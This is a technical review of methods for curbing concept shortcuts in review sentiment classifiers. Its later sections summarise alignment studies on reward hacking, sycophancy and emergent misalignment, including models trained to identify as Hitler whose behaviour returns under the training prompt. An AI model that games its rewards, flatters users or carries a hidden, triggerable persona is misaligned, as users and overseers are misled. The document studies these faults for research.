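None of these experiments tested a naturally skewed review topic, such as service in Yelp. All the methods need sentiment labels, but they differ in the other labels they need for training:

| Method | Extra training labels | Closest test on reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal group weights, group DRO | concept label for every review | none |
| Just Train Twice | none | planted beer topics |
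| Deep feature reweighting | concept labels for a small balanced set | planted "book" and "movie" |
| Zhou and Zhu's method | none | planted beer topics |
| Preserving neighbourhoods | none | planted "book" and "movie" |
| IRM | environment of every review | substituted actors' names |

When a language model has already labelled the concepts in every review, group weighting takes almost no extra work and is a sensible baseline. Group DRO is the next method to try if the classifier remains much less accurate on one group than on the others. When few reviews have concept labels, deep feature reweighting makes better use of those labels.

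Even methods that train without concept labels need them in the validation data, which is used to choose settings such as λ and when to stop training. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings for Just Train Twice by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA, both below the results of ordinary training. The validation set can be small, though. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled images worked as well as the full set, but half that number lowered worst-group accuracy to 76.0%.

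A random validation sample of 1,000 invented reviews would contain only about 60 positive service reviews. At 88% accuracy, the margin of error for that group would be about 8 points, which is too wide to choose between similar settings. Sampling 150 reviews from each group instead would take 600 reviews in total and narrow the margin to about 5 points. A language model can find candidate reviews for each group, and people can check their concept labels.

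Balancing several concepts at once creates overlapping groups, which group DRO is not designed to handle. For toxic comments, Liu and colleagues defined four groups by label and by whether a comment mentioned any demographic identity. Merging food and service this way would be a mistake if one leans positive and the other negative, because their skews could cancel out. Ravuru and Srivastava balanced each of their patterns separately and pooled the results. Doing the same with concepts avoids this problem, but the pooled set needs to be recounted because overlaps can bring back some skew.

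Tiny groups are a problem for every method that relies on group labels. If only five positive reviews mentioned service, equal group weights would count each of them 500 times, and the network could memorise them. Deep feature reweighting would have a balanced set of only 20 reviews to fit a head that takes 768 inputs from DistilBERT.

Sagawa and colleagues adjust group DRO for group size by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant chosen on validation data. This gives more weight to small groups, where models tend to do worse on new examples than on training examples. On Waterbirds, whose smallest group has 56 images, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. It cannot make up for the lack of variety in a group of only five reviews. For a group that small, it is better to cap the weights at perhaps 10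 and look for more reviews of that kind, setting some aside for validation before training on the rest.

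## Removing concept information from the text representation

A classification head can use a concept only if the embedding encodes it. Concept erasure therefore edits the embedding so that the head can no longer detect, for example, whether a review mentions service. The reviews and their weights stay the same. It is hard to remove the concept without also removing the reviewer's opinion.

### How CURE works

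Kocak and colleagues designed CURE specifically for concept shortcuts. It freezes the pretrained language model and trains several small networks on the model's output. Below, x is a review's embedding, c is its concept and |C| is the number of concepts.

The first network is a concept classifier, which learns to predict the concept c from x. Its loss is the usual −log P(c | x), which is small when the classifier gives the right concept a high probability. After training, the classifier's weights stay fixed.

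A second network, the content extractor g, turns x into a new embedding g(x) that should leave the concept classifier guessing. Its loss measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from uniform:

L_concept = Σ_c P(c | g(x)) log [ P(c | g(x)) / (1/|C|) ]

With four concepts, the loss is 0.45 if the classifier gives one of them 70% and the others 10% each, and zero if it gives each 25%. (The published formula also raises 1/|C| to a power τ, described as a temperature, but this only adds a constant and so has no effect on training.)

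The extractor could reach a loss of zero by turning every review into the same list of numbers, which would destroy the sentiment too. CURE therefore adds a reversal network h, which tries to rebuild the original embedding. The penalty is the squared distance between the rebuilt embedding and the original:

L_content = ‖h(g(x)) − x‖²

Training alternates between the two networks. First, h learns to reconstruct x while g stays fixed. Then h stays fixed while g minimises L_concept + λL_content, where λ sets the importance of preserving the content.

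The last new part is a debiasing module k, which processes both the original embedding and the extracted one. To remove a shortcut, CURE pulls the two results together:

L_remove = max(0, 1 − cos(k(x), k(g(x))) − M)

The cosine is 1 when the two results point in the same direction. The margin M, between 0 and 1, sets how much of a difference to tolerate. At M = 0.2 the loss disappears once the cosine reaches 0.8, while M = 0 requires a perfect match. To strengthen a skew that someone wants to keep, CURE pushes the results apart instead:

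L_enhance = max(0, cos(k(x), k(g(x))) − M)

Finally, a sentiment head learns from k(x) by ordinary training, and the module continues to train along with it.

### Results on IMDB and Yelp

These are the results on Kocak and colleagues' out-of-distribution test, which uses the least skewed concepts:

| Dataset and model | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, CURE | F1, ordinary training | F1, CURE |
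|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, DistilBERT | 81.67% | 84.00% | 82.20 | 84.36 |
| IMDB, MPNet | 79.33% | 81.50% | 80.19 | 81.22 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 78.83% | 83.50% | 74.85 | 84.51 |
| Yelp, DistilBERT | 89.75% | 92.00% | 90.44 | 92.12 |
| Yelp, MPNet | 89.00% | 90.75% | 88.30 | 90.68 |
| Yelp, RoBERTa | 89.25% | 91.50% | 89.64 | 91.33 |

RoBERTa gained the most on IMDB, with 4.7 points of accuracy and nearly 10 points of F1. The other accuracy gains were all close to 2 points. On test reviews about the same concepts as the training set, CURE gained between 0.5 and 2.3 points.

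The comparison methods were RAZOR's rewriting and focal loss, which gives more weight to examples the model classifies poorly. On the out-of-distribution test, both scored within 2 points of ordinary training, and RAZOR tied with CURE for MPNet on Yelp. In a smaller trial with LLaMA3-1B, CURE raised accuracy from 70.67% to 73.83% on IMDB and from 93.25% to 93.50% on Yelp.

Removing the reversal network lowered accuracy in all six cases. Five of the losses were between 0.5 and 3.2 points, but RoBERTa on Yelp fell from 91.50% to 79.75%, well below its accuracy with ordinary training. Kocak and colleagues suggest that the extractor had started to map all reviews to similar embeddings. RoBERTa's F1 score of 83.09 on Yelp fits a classifier that recognised 199 of 200 positive reviews but only 120 of 200 negative ones.

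CURE took about 59 milliseconds of training per review on an Nvidia A100 chip, compared with 11 for ordinary training and more than 600 for RAZOR. All three took about a millisecond to classify a new review. The training figure for CURE appears to leave out the time GPT-4o took to label concepts. Kocak and colleagues call CURE "unsupervised", which is generous because it needs a concept label for every training review, although it needs no human labels.

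### Did CURE remove a shortcut?

The accuracies for ordinary training and CURE are all multiples of 1/600 on IMDB and 1/400 on Yelp, so the test sets probably had 600 and 400 reviews. If the two classifiers had been tested on separate samples of that size, the margin of error for a difference would be about 4.4 points on IMDB and 4.1 on Yelp. Only RoBERTa's gain on IMDB exceeds that, and only just. Testing both on the same reviews makes the true margin smaller. Still, RoBERTa's gain on Yelp is nine reviews, which would be statistically significant only if there were at most about 21 reviews that only one classifier got right. All six differences are gains, which is better evidence than any one of them, although the three models share the same test reviews.

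Accuracy and F1 together also show which labels improved. Assuming that half of each test set is positive, the classifiers labelled these shares correctly:

| Dataset and model | Positive reviews, before → after CURE | Negative reviews, before → after CURE |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, DistilBERT | 84.7% → 86.3% | 78.7% → 81.7% |
| IMDB, MPNet | 83.7% → 80.0% | 75.0% → 83.0% |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 63.0% → 90.0% | 94.7% → 77.0% |
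| Yelp, DistilBERT | 97.0% → 93.5% | 82.5% → 90.5% |
| Yelp, MPNet | 83.0% → 90.0% | 95.0% → 91.5% |
| Yelp, RoBERTa | 93.0% → 89.5% | 85.5% → 93.5% |

RoBERTa's large gain on IMDB came mostly from labeling more reviews positive, 339 out of 600 instead of 205. The reported F1 covers only the positive label, so this change raised it. F1 for the negative label rose only from 81.7 to 82.4.

Moving the cut-off between "positive" and "negative" might have achieved much the same. If the scores within each label follow bell curves of equal width, I estimate roughly that the best cut-off would give ordinary RoBERTa an accuracy of about 83.5%, equal to CURE's reported result, and would raise CURE to about 84.4%. CURE's average gain across all six cases would shrink from 2.6 points to about 1.3. A concept shortcut could itself cause a lean toward one label. For instance, a classifier that associates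 humor with positive reviews might lean negative on unfamiliar topics. But the lean could also vary from one training run to the next, so the comparison needs several runs and a cut-off chosen on separate reviews.

CURE's extractor learns to hide the topics in the training set, but the out-of-distribution test reviews are mainly about other topics. A gain on those reviews could mean that the classifier relies less on topics in general, but it doesn't show that the classifier has stopped using a particular shortcut, such as associating humor with praise. Kocak and colleagues do not report Bias@C, which would have measured the shortcut more directly. They also do not compare CURE with the rebalancing that Zhou and colleagues proposed, although their concept labels would have made that easy.

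It is also unclear how much concept information CURE removes. The extractor is trained against only one fixed classifier, so it could succeed by moving the topic to a part of the embedding that this classifier doesn't use. The reversal network may make this more likely, because if it could rebuild x perfectly from g(x), then g(x) would still contain everything in x, including the topic. Kocak and colleagues take the fact that both losses fell together during training as a sign that topic and content are at least partly separable, but hidden topic information would produce the same curves. Training a new concept classifier on g(x) could distinguish between these explanations.

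That check is worth running because Kumar, Tan and Sharma found in an earlier paper, *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), that adversarial removal, which trains a model against a concept classifier, did not remove all the concept's features. CURE's last step could also undo some of the erasure, because it keeps training the debiasing module on skewed reviews with a loss that doesn't penalize concept information.

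Kocak and colleagues found that accuracy declined unevenly on both familiar and out-of-distribution reviews as the margin increased. They interpret this as control over the shortcut, but accuracy can fall for many reasons. A plot of Bias@C against the margin would be more convincing.

### Erasing a concept with a formula

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, replaces CURE's competing networks with a single calculation. It protects against linear classifiers, which multiply each number in the embedding by a weight and add up the results. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, in *LEACE* (2023), proved that no linear classifier can use the embedding to detect a concept if and only if the average embedding is the same with and without the concept. Their method makes the averages equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible:

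r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average embedding over all reviews. W rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the direction in which the two averages differ, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. For a concept that is either present or absent, LEACE removes a single direction from DistilBERT's 768-dimensional embeddings.

Belrose and colleagues used it to remove gender from BERT's embeddings of short biographies, so that a linear classifier could no longer detect gender. A classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the typical gap between women and men in how often it recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the profession classifier on the erased embeddings, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap grew back to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement.

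An older method, null-space projection, trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, removes the direction it uses, and repeats. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from BERT, 20 rounds of null-space projection removed 360 dimensions, while LEACE removed 17. Kumar and colleagues found that the more the concept correlated with the main task, the more null-space projection also removed features needed for that task, until the classifier did no better than chance.

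*PRIFT* (Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the confounding concept in ordinary language and projects its direction out of the representation. In its simplest form, projecting out a direction u of length 1 gives

x − (u · x)u

How well any such projection works depends on the direction. Removing a direction for "service" that reflects only the topic preserves sentiment, but if the direction also points towards complaints, perhaps because the model associates service with rude waiters, the projection removes some of the evidence of sentiment. Unlike LEACE, the projection does not guarantee equal averages unless the description happens to produce the right direction.

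### Why erasing a skewed concept can erase sentiment

In the invented set of 10,000 reviews, 30% of the reviews that mention service are positive, compared with 55% of the others. Suppose one number in the embedding encodes only sentiment, with +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. Its average is −0.4 for service reviews and +0.1 for the rest. A linear classifier could therefore use this number to help detect mentions of service, even though it contains no information about topic beyond what can be inferred from sentiment. Any method that makes the two averages equal has to change this number.

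Suppose the embedding also has a second number, which is 1 if the review mentions service and 0 if not. LEACE makes the second number the same for every review and shifts the first:

| Group | Sentiment number before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Service, positive | +1.0 | +1.4 |
| Service, negative | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| No service, positive | +1.0 | +0.9 |
| No service, negative | −1.0 | −1.1 |

Both averages are now zero, as required, but service reviews have gained half a point relative to the others. LEACE has removed the mention of service but introduced a bias towards "positive" in these reviews. The four groups still have the right signs because their sentiment was perfectly clear to begin with, but a mild complaint about service that scored −0.3 before would now score +0.1 and count as praise.

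He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable. Let m₊ and m₋ be the average embeddings of positive and negative reviews, and suppose that within each label the average is the same with and without service. The average for all service reviews is then 0.30m₊ + 0.70m₋, and for the others it is 0.55m₊ + 0.45m₋. The difference is

−0.25(m₊ − m₋)

The factor −0.25 is the concept skew. The difference is zero only if the skew is zero or if positive and negative reviews have the same average embedding. In the second case, no linear classifier can detect sentiment. So when a concept is skewed, removing it from the embedding both overall and within each label also removes any linear sentiment signal.

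He and colleagues also estimate how much hiding the concept lowers the classifier's overall performance. Suppose a classifier ranks a positive review above a negative one 90% of the time. With a skew of −25 points, their formula predicts that this rate falls to 83% when only the negative review mentions service and rises to about 95% when only the positive one does. The first kind of pair is nearly three times as common in the invented set, so overall AUROC falls by about 1.3 points. With a skew of −60 points, the 83% would be about 70%.

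For a concept shortcut, it is better to hide the concept within each sentiment label. Bias@C also makes its comparisons within each label, because a mention of service should not change how the classifier treats praise or complaints. He et al. propose a version of LEACE for this, called TC-LEACE, which removes the differences between reviews with and without the concept, both among positive reviews and among negative ones. This removes at most two directions from the representation. In the example above, it would leave the sentiment number unchanged and remove everything from the second number that cannot be inferred from sentiment. TC-LEACE needs the sentiment and concept labels of each review only when it is fitted, not when it is applied to new reviews.

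So far the evidence for TC-LEACE comes from images. He and colleagues tested LEACE on 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, and for all four image models the erased attribute was still detectable among photographs with the same label. They also used chest X-rays, in which a chest tube strongly suggests a collapsed lung. TC-LEACE restored most of the diagnostic performance that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE, and it left about as much information about the tube among X-rays with the same diagnosis as LEACE did.

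Another way to protect sentiment is to fit ordinary LEACE on reviews balanced so that service and sentiment are uncorrelated. The invented set has enough positive service reviews for a balanced sample of 2,400. Sentiment alone would then no longer make the averages differ. But LEACE removes only one direction, so it could leave traces of service if reviewers write about it differently in praise and complaints. The sample is also small for 768 dimensions. He and colleagues show that the squared error from estimating the direction grows in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the number of reviews.

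Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, keep the requirement of equal averages but add a second one. Their method, SPLICE, chooses a projection P that satisfies

P Cov(x, c) = 0 and P Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y)

where c is the concept and y the label. The first equation hides the concept, and the second preserves the linear relationship between the embedding and the label. They tested it on biographies of professors, erasing gender, and on toxic comments in three languages, erasing the language. As the correlation in the training data grew, SPLICE increasingly outperformed LEACE in both average and worst-group accuracy on test sets without the correlation.

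SPLICE's advantage over LEACE depends on whether and how the head is retrained after the erasure. Holstege and colleagues prove that if the head is retrained without a penalty on large weights, the two methods lead to exactly the same predictions. The predictions can differ if the head has such a penalty, as in these experiments, or if it is not retrained. SPLICE also faces the conflict that He and colleagues describe. When a concept is skewed, preserving the sentiment signal leaves the concept detectable within at least one label.

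### Beyond linear classifiers

A head with one linear layer cannot use the concept information that LEACE removes, at least on the reviews used to fit LEACE. A deeper network might still recover the concept from nonlinear patterns. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove such patterns gradually and track how much useful information is lost. The loss was smaller for embeddings from more capable models, which separate concepts better. This suggests that results for DistilBERT may overstate how much useful information would be lost with newer models.

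Better separation does not help with information that the concept and the label share. In a simulation in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), features unrelated to the erased concept remained almost perfectly recoverable, while a related feature degraded steadily as its dependence on the concept grew. Erasing the concept of service is likely to degrade the information from words such as "rude" and "attentive" in the same way, because they reflect both the topic and the reviewer's opinion. *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* (2023) argues against removing spurious features completely for this reason.

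Anyone who erases service from a review classifier should therefore test the result in two ways. The first test is whether new concept classifiers, both linear and nonlinear, can detect service in reviews not used for the erasure, with positive and negative reviews tested separately. The second is whether Bias@C moves towards the score of a classifier trained on balanced data without a large loss of accuracy. Belrose and colleagues also removed a random direction in their language-model experiments, which would be a useful control here. If removing a random direction changes Bias@C as much as removing the service direction does, the improvement has little to do with erasing service.

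## Shortcuts in prompts and in the tuning of large language models

In-context learning relies on a few labelled reviews in the prompt, and a skew in those examples could mislead a model much as a skew in training data does. Zhou and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, with eight examples in each prompt. In a skewed prompt, the four reviews with the concept all had one label and the four without it had the other. In a balanced prompt, both labels were equally common in each set of four. They averaged the results over three different selections of examples. These are the Bias@C scores, in points:

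| Concept | Label of the concept examples in the skewed prompt | Balanced prompt | Skewed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB: acting | positive | 3.58 | 3.99 |
| IMDB: comedy | positive | 3.70 | 5.64 |
| IMDB: music | positive | 6.40 | 5.45 |
| Yelp: food | positive | 2.97 | 1.70 |
| Yelp: service | unclear | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Yelp: price | positive | −0.87 | 1.17 |
| Shoes: size | negative | 0.95 | −2.64 |
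| Shoes: color | positive | 9.46 | 10.99 |
| Shoes: style | positive | 11.58 | 12.56 |
| CEBaB: food | positive | 0.66 | 3.24 |
| CEBaB: service | unclear | 0.65 | −2.77 |
| CEBaB: ambiance | positive | 2.58 | 2.21 |

Excluding service, the score moved in the direction of the examples for seven of the ten concepts. The two service rows are hard to interpret because the paper's text describes Yelp's service score as changing from positive to negative, but in the table only CEBaB's does. The table's headings also swap the two datasets' leans, so the researchers may have switched the two patterns when they built the prompts. If they did, nine of the twelve scores moved as expected, by an average of 1.2 points. If not, seven did, and the average is 0.5. Fine-tuning on exaggerated data had moved DistilBERT's scores by an average of 6.3 points and LLaMA2's by 1.8.

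Several of these shifts could be chance. With four groups of 1,000 test reviews and an accuracy of 96%, a single score has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, which is larger than the rise for comedy or the fall for music. Accuracy on reviews with the concept hardly changed, averaging 76.8% with balanced prompts and 76.4% with skewed ones.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that a few examples are not enough to create a strong shortcut. GPT-3.5 could also classify most reviews without any examples, so it had little need to infer a rule from them. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) is consistent with this. It compares correctly labelled examples with ones whose positive and negative labels are swapped, and concludes that small language models cannot flip their predictions to match the swapped labels. If eight plainly wrong labels have so little effect, eight correct ones that happen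 to share a topic should have even less. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) examines a related shortcut based on the length of the examples. Neither paper tests a concept skew, so GPT-3.5's results are a weak guide to current models.

Balanced prompts did not bring the scores to zero. Style still scored 11.58, almost the same as DistilBERT's 11.56 after fine-tuning on the original shoe reviews. Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining score to a spurious correlation already in the model and offer no remedy. GPT-3.5 may have learned from reviews on the web to associate style with praise. But favourable reviews that mention style may also be easier to classify, in which case much of DistilBERT's score for style has little to do with its training data.

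### The ambiance test

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, have adapted the fine-tuning experiment to test their own methods. They score CEBaB's restaurant reviews from 0 to 4 and train a model only on reviews that mention ambiance and score 3 or 4, and reviews that don't mention it and score 0, 1 or 2. They then test the model on reviews with the opposite pattern.

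Every training label is correct, but a model can fit the labels equally well by judging what the reviewer thought or by treating any mention of ambiance as praise. The second rule always picks the right end of the scale in training and the wrong end in the test. Two of the four combinations of topic and sentiment have no training reviews, so there are no exceptions to give more weight to, and dropping reviews cannot balance the labels.

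Other faults that concern alignment researchers arise in the same way. If a model learns arithmetic from conversations in which the user's answer is always right, it may learn to agree with users instead of checking their work. The ambiance test is an easy substitute for such cases because the shortcut is known and simple to measure. Its concept skew is far more extreme than that of an ordinary review set, at 100 points compared with 25 in the invented service reviews. Even Zhou and colleagues' exaggerated data kept both positive and negative reviews without the concept.

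Their filtered datasets have been used similarly in research on reward models, which score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) fine-tunes Llama 3 8B on skewed Yelp, IMDB and shoe reviews, then trains it further with either an ordinary reward model or one designed to resist spurious correlations, and compares the results using Bias@C.

### Stating the shortcut during training

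In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) propose telling the model about the shortcut during training. For the ambiance test, they add a sentence such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews" to every training prompt, without changing the reviews or labels. They leave the sentence out at test time.

They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from 2024, at least ten times per setting and averaged its accuracy, weighting the five scores equally. On the reversed reviews, the model trained with the sentence did much better than one trained without it, and better than the model before fine-tuning. The best wording recovered most of the accuracy lost to the skewed data. (The paper shows the accuracies in charts, without exact figures.) Adding a corrective instruction only at test time, after normal training, made little difference.

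Of the six wordings they tried, those that stated the pattern as a fact worked better than those that told the model to give such reviews higher scores. Specifying the exact scores was slightly worse than saying "higher". Control sentences that made the same claim about food or shoe size did much worse, so the benefit comes from naming the right concept, not just from using a different prompt in training.

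Each prompt in the experiment ended with a list of the review's concepts, such as "food, service", which made the shortcut easier to learn and to name. The model could look for the word "ambiance" in the list without recognising the topic in the review. A second experiment, with food as the concept and no such list, is closer to a real concept shortcut. The method again did significantly better than all the alternatives tested.

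### Why the statement may help

Wichers and colleagues explain the effect with a simple formula. Let T measure how strongly a model uses the shortcut, for example by how many points its accuracy falls when the pattern reverses. After training with the added sentence, the value under an ordinary prompt is

T = T₀ + k(T* − Tₛ)

T₀ is the untrained model's value under an ordinary prompt, and Tₛ is its value when the prompt includes the sentence. T* is the level that best fits the training labels, and k is the share of the change that carries over when the sentence is removed.

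Suppose T₀ is 0, T* is 60 points and k is 0.9. If the sentence alone makes the untrained model rely on ambiance enough to lose 50 points, T ends at 9. If the sentence is about shoe size and has no such effect, T ends at 54. In the first case, the prompt already accounts for most of the pattern in the labels, so training builds little of it into the model's default behaviour. The small companion model in Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, which received only the shortcut patterns, had a similar purpose.

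The formula suggests a way to choose a sentence that takes little compute, which is to try several on the untrained model and pick the one that brings out the shortcut most strongly. In the ambiance test, the correlation between that strength and accuracy after training was 0.90. This is encouraging, but it probably rests on about nine prompts, which would give a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 0.98. The set also included irrelevant sentences, so the correlation may largely reflect the difference between relevant and irrelevant ones. In three other tasks, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.69. In one of them, the added sentence told the model to behave as if the user's solution were right, and replacing "behave" with "respond" made the method much less effective.

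A sentence in the training prompt can also suppress something the developer wants the model to learn. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on responses that were both playful and brief, using a prompt that asked for brevity. The model learned to be playful but stayed about as wordy as before. When the responses were empathetic and playful and the prompt asked for playfulness, the model learned neither trait, because playful responses also tend to be empathetic. A sentence about ambiance should be safer, since it doesn't help the model judge what a reviewer thought. "Reviews that complain about the service are negative" would be a poor choice because it describes real evidence of sentiment.

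### When the shortcut comes back

Inoculation prompting makes the shortcut less likely by default but does not remove it. When Wichers and colleagues put a sentence about ambiance back into the test prompt, the model trained with such sentences was less accurate on the reversed reviews than the model trained without them. On two of their other tasks, preliminary results suggested that the protection weakens with longer training.

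Later research on other behaviours found the same weakness. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on data that led them to identify as Hitler. Their training prompts asked for the kind of answer a well-known person from the 20th century might give. None of the models identified as Hitler without a prompt, but the rate was 90% with the training prompt, and close paraphrases also brought the behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports correlational evidence, from two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models, that prompts revive a behaviour most strongly when they put the model in an internal state like the one during training. Similarity of internal state predicted the effect better than similarity of wording.

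A review classifier is at risk when a prompt happens to resemble the training sentence. A restaurant owner might ask for the sentiment of reviews "with particular attention to ambiance". A developer can test a few such prompts on reversed reviews before releasing the classifier.

The method also depends on the model following the sentence before it is fine-tuned. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such prompts often failed to bring out harmful behaviour, possibly because the model refused. A claim about restaurant reviews is unlikely to cause a refusal, but a model without instruction training may ignore it.

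### Training a model to agree with itself

Consistency training needs no statement of the shortcut and usually no human labels. It trains a model to give similar answers to different versions of a question, or across several attempts at the same one. In general form, it minimises

average of d(f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂))

where x is a prompt, τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting it or sampling an answer, f is the model's output or internal state, and d measures the disagreement.

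Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven such methods on seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Both researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They first gave the models a fault by fine-tuning, then applied consistency training and measured the fault again. For the ambiance shortcut, they trained on 2,019 filtered reviews and tested on 4,279 that broke the pattern. Before consistency training, the smaller models followed the shortcut on about 40% of the test reviews. The table shows how much that rate changed, on average, in models of up to 20 billion parameters:

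| Method | What the model learns from | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | the most probable of three sampled answers | +2.2 |
| Diverse decoding | the best of three differently generated answers, as ranked by another model | −3.9 |
| Multi-view consistency | answers that stay the same in another format | +2.5 |
| Self-refinement | its own revised draft | +0.1 |
| Self-rewarding | its answer with its own score attached | −2.7 |
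| Activation consistency (ACT) | matching internal states for prompts with and without a biasing cue | +9.5 |
| Bias-augmented consistency (BCT) | matching answers for prompts with and without a biasing cue | −13.2 |

Across all methods and models, including the largest, the shortcut weakened in 86 of 173 runs, almost exactly half. Africa and Mani call this neutral, which fairly describes the first five methods on average. Individual runs varied a lot, with standard deviations of 8 to 12 points. ACT and BCT had larger average effects that partly cancel out in the total. ACT weakened the shortcut in 6 of 20 runs and BCT in 14 of 20, though neither result is statistically significant.

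The largest models may behave differently. At 70 billion parameters, the shortcut weakened in nine of ten runs, by an average of 25.5 points. But the ten runs came from only two models, with one random seed each, so they are closer to two independent results than to ten.

Consistency training did affect other faults. It reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, in 63% of runs. It also reduced emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour that follows narrow training on bad advice, in 72%. It reduced sycophancy, or undue agreement with the user, in only 25% and usually made it worse. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy persists because it is a stable habit, while reward hacking takes many forms that are rarely consistent with one another.

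A model's answers can be consistent and still wrong. If it treats every mention of ambiance as praise, it will do so in a plain answer, a step-by-step answer and a revised draft. Choosing the most probable answer can even strengthen this bias. Suppose a review deserves a 1, but the model gives it a 4 on 70% of attempts and a 1 on the rest. The most probable of three sampled answers is then 4 unless all three are 1, so the new training label is wrong 97% of the time. If the model gave the 4 on only 30% of attempts, the new label would be wrong about 3% of the time. The method amplifies whichever answer is already more common, and the two effects could cancel out across many reviews.

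Africa and Mani's data may have made the shortcut even harder to correct. The reviews for the consistency stage apparently came from the unused half of the filtered set, in which every review that mentions ambiance has a high score. On those reviews, the shortcut leads to the same label as the reviewer's real opinion, so agreement could not distinguish the two.

Consistency training would be more useful if it made the model's predictions agree on two versions of a review that differ only in whether they mention ambiance. Veitch and colleagues similarly require that changing the topic not change the prediction. But the developer would then have to know which concept to vary and write the pairs, so the method would lose its main attraction. The original answer would also have to be right, because a model can match a wrong answer as easily as a correct one.

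### Using or ignoring a feature on request

Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Focus on This, Not That!*, train a model to follow instructions about which features to use. Their method, focus instruction tuning, first appeared in 2024. Each training prompt tells the model to focus on a feature, ignore one, or do both, apart from a small share with no such instruction. The correct answer depends on the instruction:

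- If the prompt says to focus on the sentiment or ignore the shortcut feature, the answer is the true label.
- If it says to focus on the shortcut feature, the answer is the label associated with that feature.

For sentiment, they had a language model insert either "Pineapple" or "Bayesian" into short film-review excerpts without changing the opinion. "Pineapple" stood for negative and "Bayesian" for positive. They tested three models on four sets in which the keyword matched the sentiment to different degrees. The table compares the average accuracy with that of ordinary fine-tuning on the true labels:

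| Model | Ignore the keyword: ordinary | Ignore the keyword: focus-tuned | Use the keyword: ordinary | Use the keyword: focus-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 95.1% | 95.4% | 44.5% | 99.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.2% | 95.0% | 44.5% | 99.8% |
| Vicuna 13B | 95.3% | 95.5% | 44.6% | 99.9% |

The focus-tuned models switched between the two rules almost perfectly. But models with ordinary fine-tuning predicted the true sentiment just as well, because the keywords were equally common with both labels in the training data, so there was no shortcut to learn. The experiment shows that the method gives control over how a model uses a feature, but not that it removes a shortcut learned from skewed reviews.

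In the invented service reviews, 70% of the reviews that mention service would still have a negative true label under the instruction "ignore service". A model could follow the instruction imperfectly and still have a low loss, so it would be sensible to balance the data first. A topic is also harder to isolate than an inserted word. Lamb and colleagues came closer to testing a topic when they used sentence pairs and treated the genre of the text, such as travel or fiction, as the feature. When told to ignore genre, the focus-tuned models were over 80% accurate even on genres absent from training. But the training data were again balanced, and in a further test the method had difficulty with features that overlap, as complaints and mentions of service do.

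### What the developer has to know

The methods differ most in how much they require before training starts:

| Method | Knowledge of the shortcut | Extra labels for training |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced prompt examples | the concept | concept labels for a few examples |
| Inoculation prompting | the concept and the direction of its skew | none |
| Consistency training from the model's own answers | none | none |
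| Consistency training on pairs | the cue that causes the bias | paired prompts |
| Focus instruction tuning | the feature and the label associated with each of its values | the feature's value in every example |

Inoculation prompting requires little information beyond a count of labels within each concept. If the count shows that reviews that mention service tend to be negative, the developer can write "Reviews that mention service have lower sentiment than other reviews" and train as usual. The controls with food and shoe size suggest that naming the wrong concept gives little protection. A wrong guess should also do little harm, since Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of performance when they used the method on data without the unwanted pattern.

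Focus instruction tuning takes more preparation, but it suits a classifier whose users disagree about which features should affect its predictions. Consistency training is the only one of these methods that works on a shortcut nobody has identified, but it was unreliable on the ambiance test.
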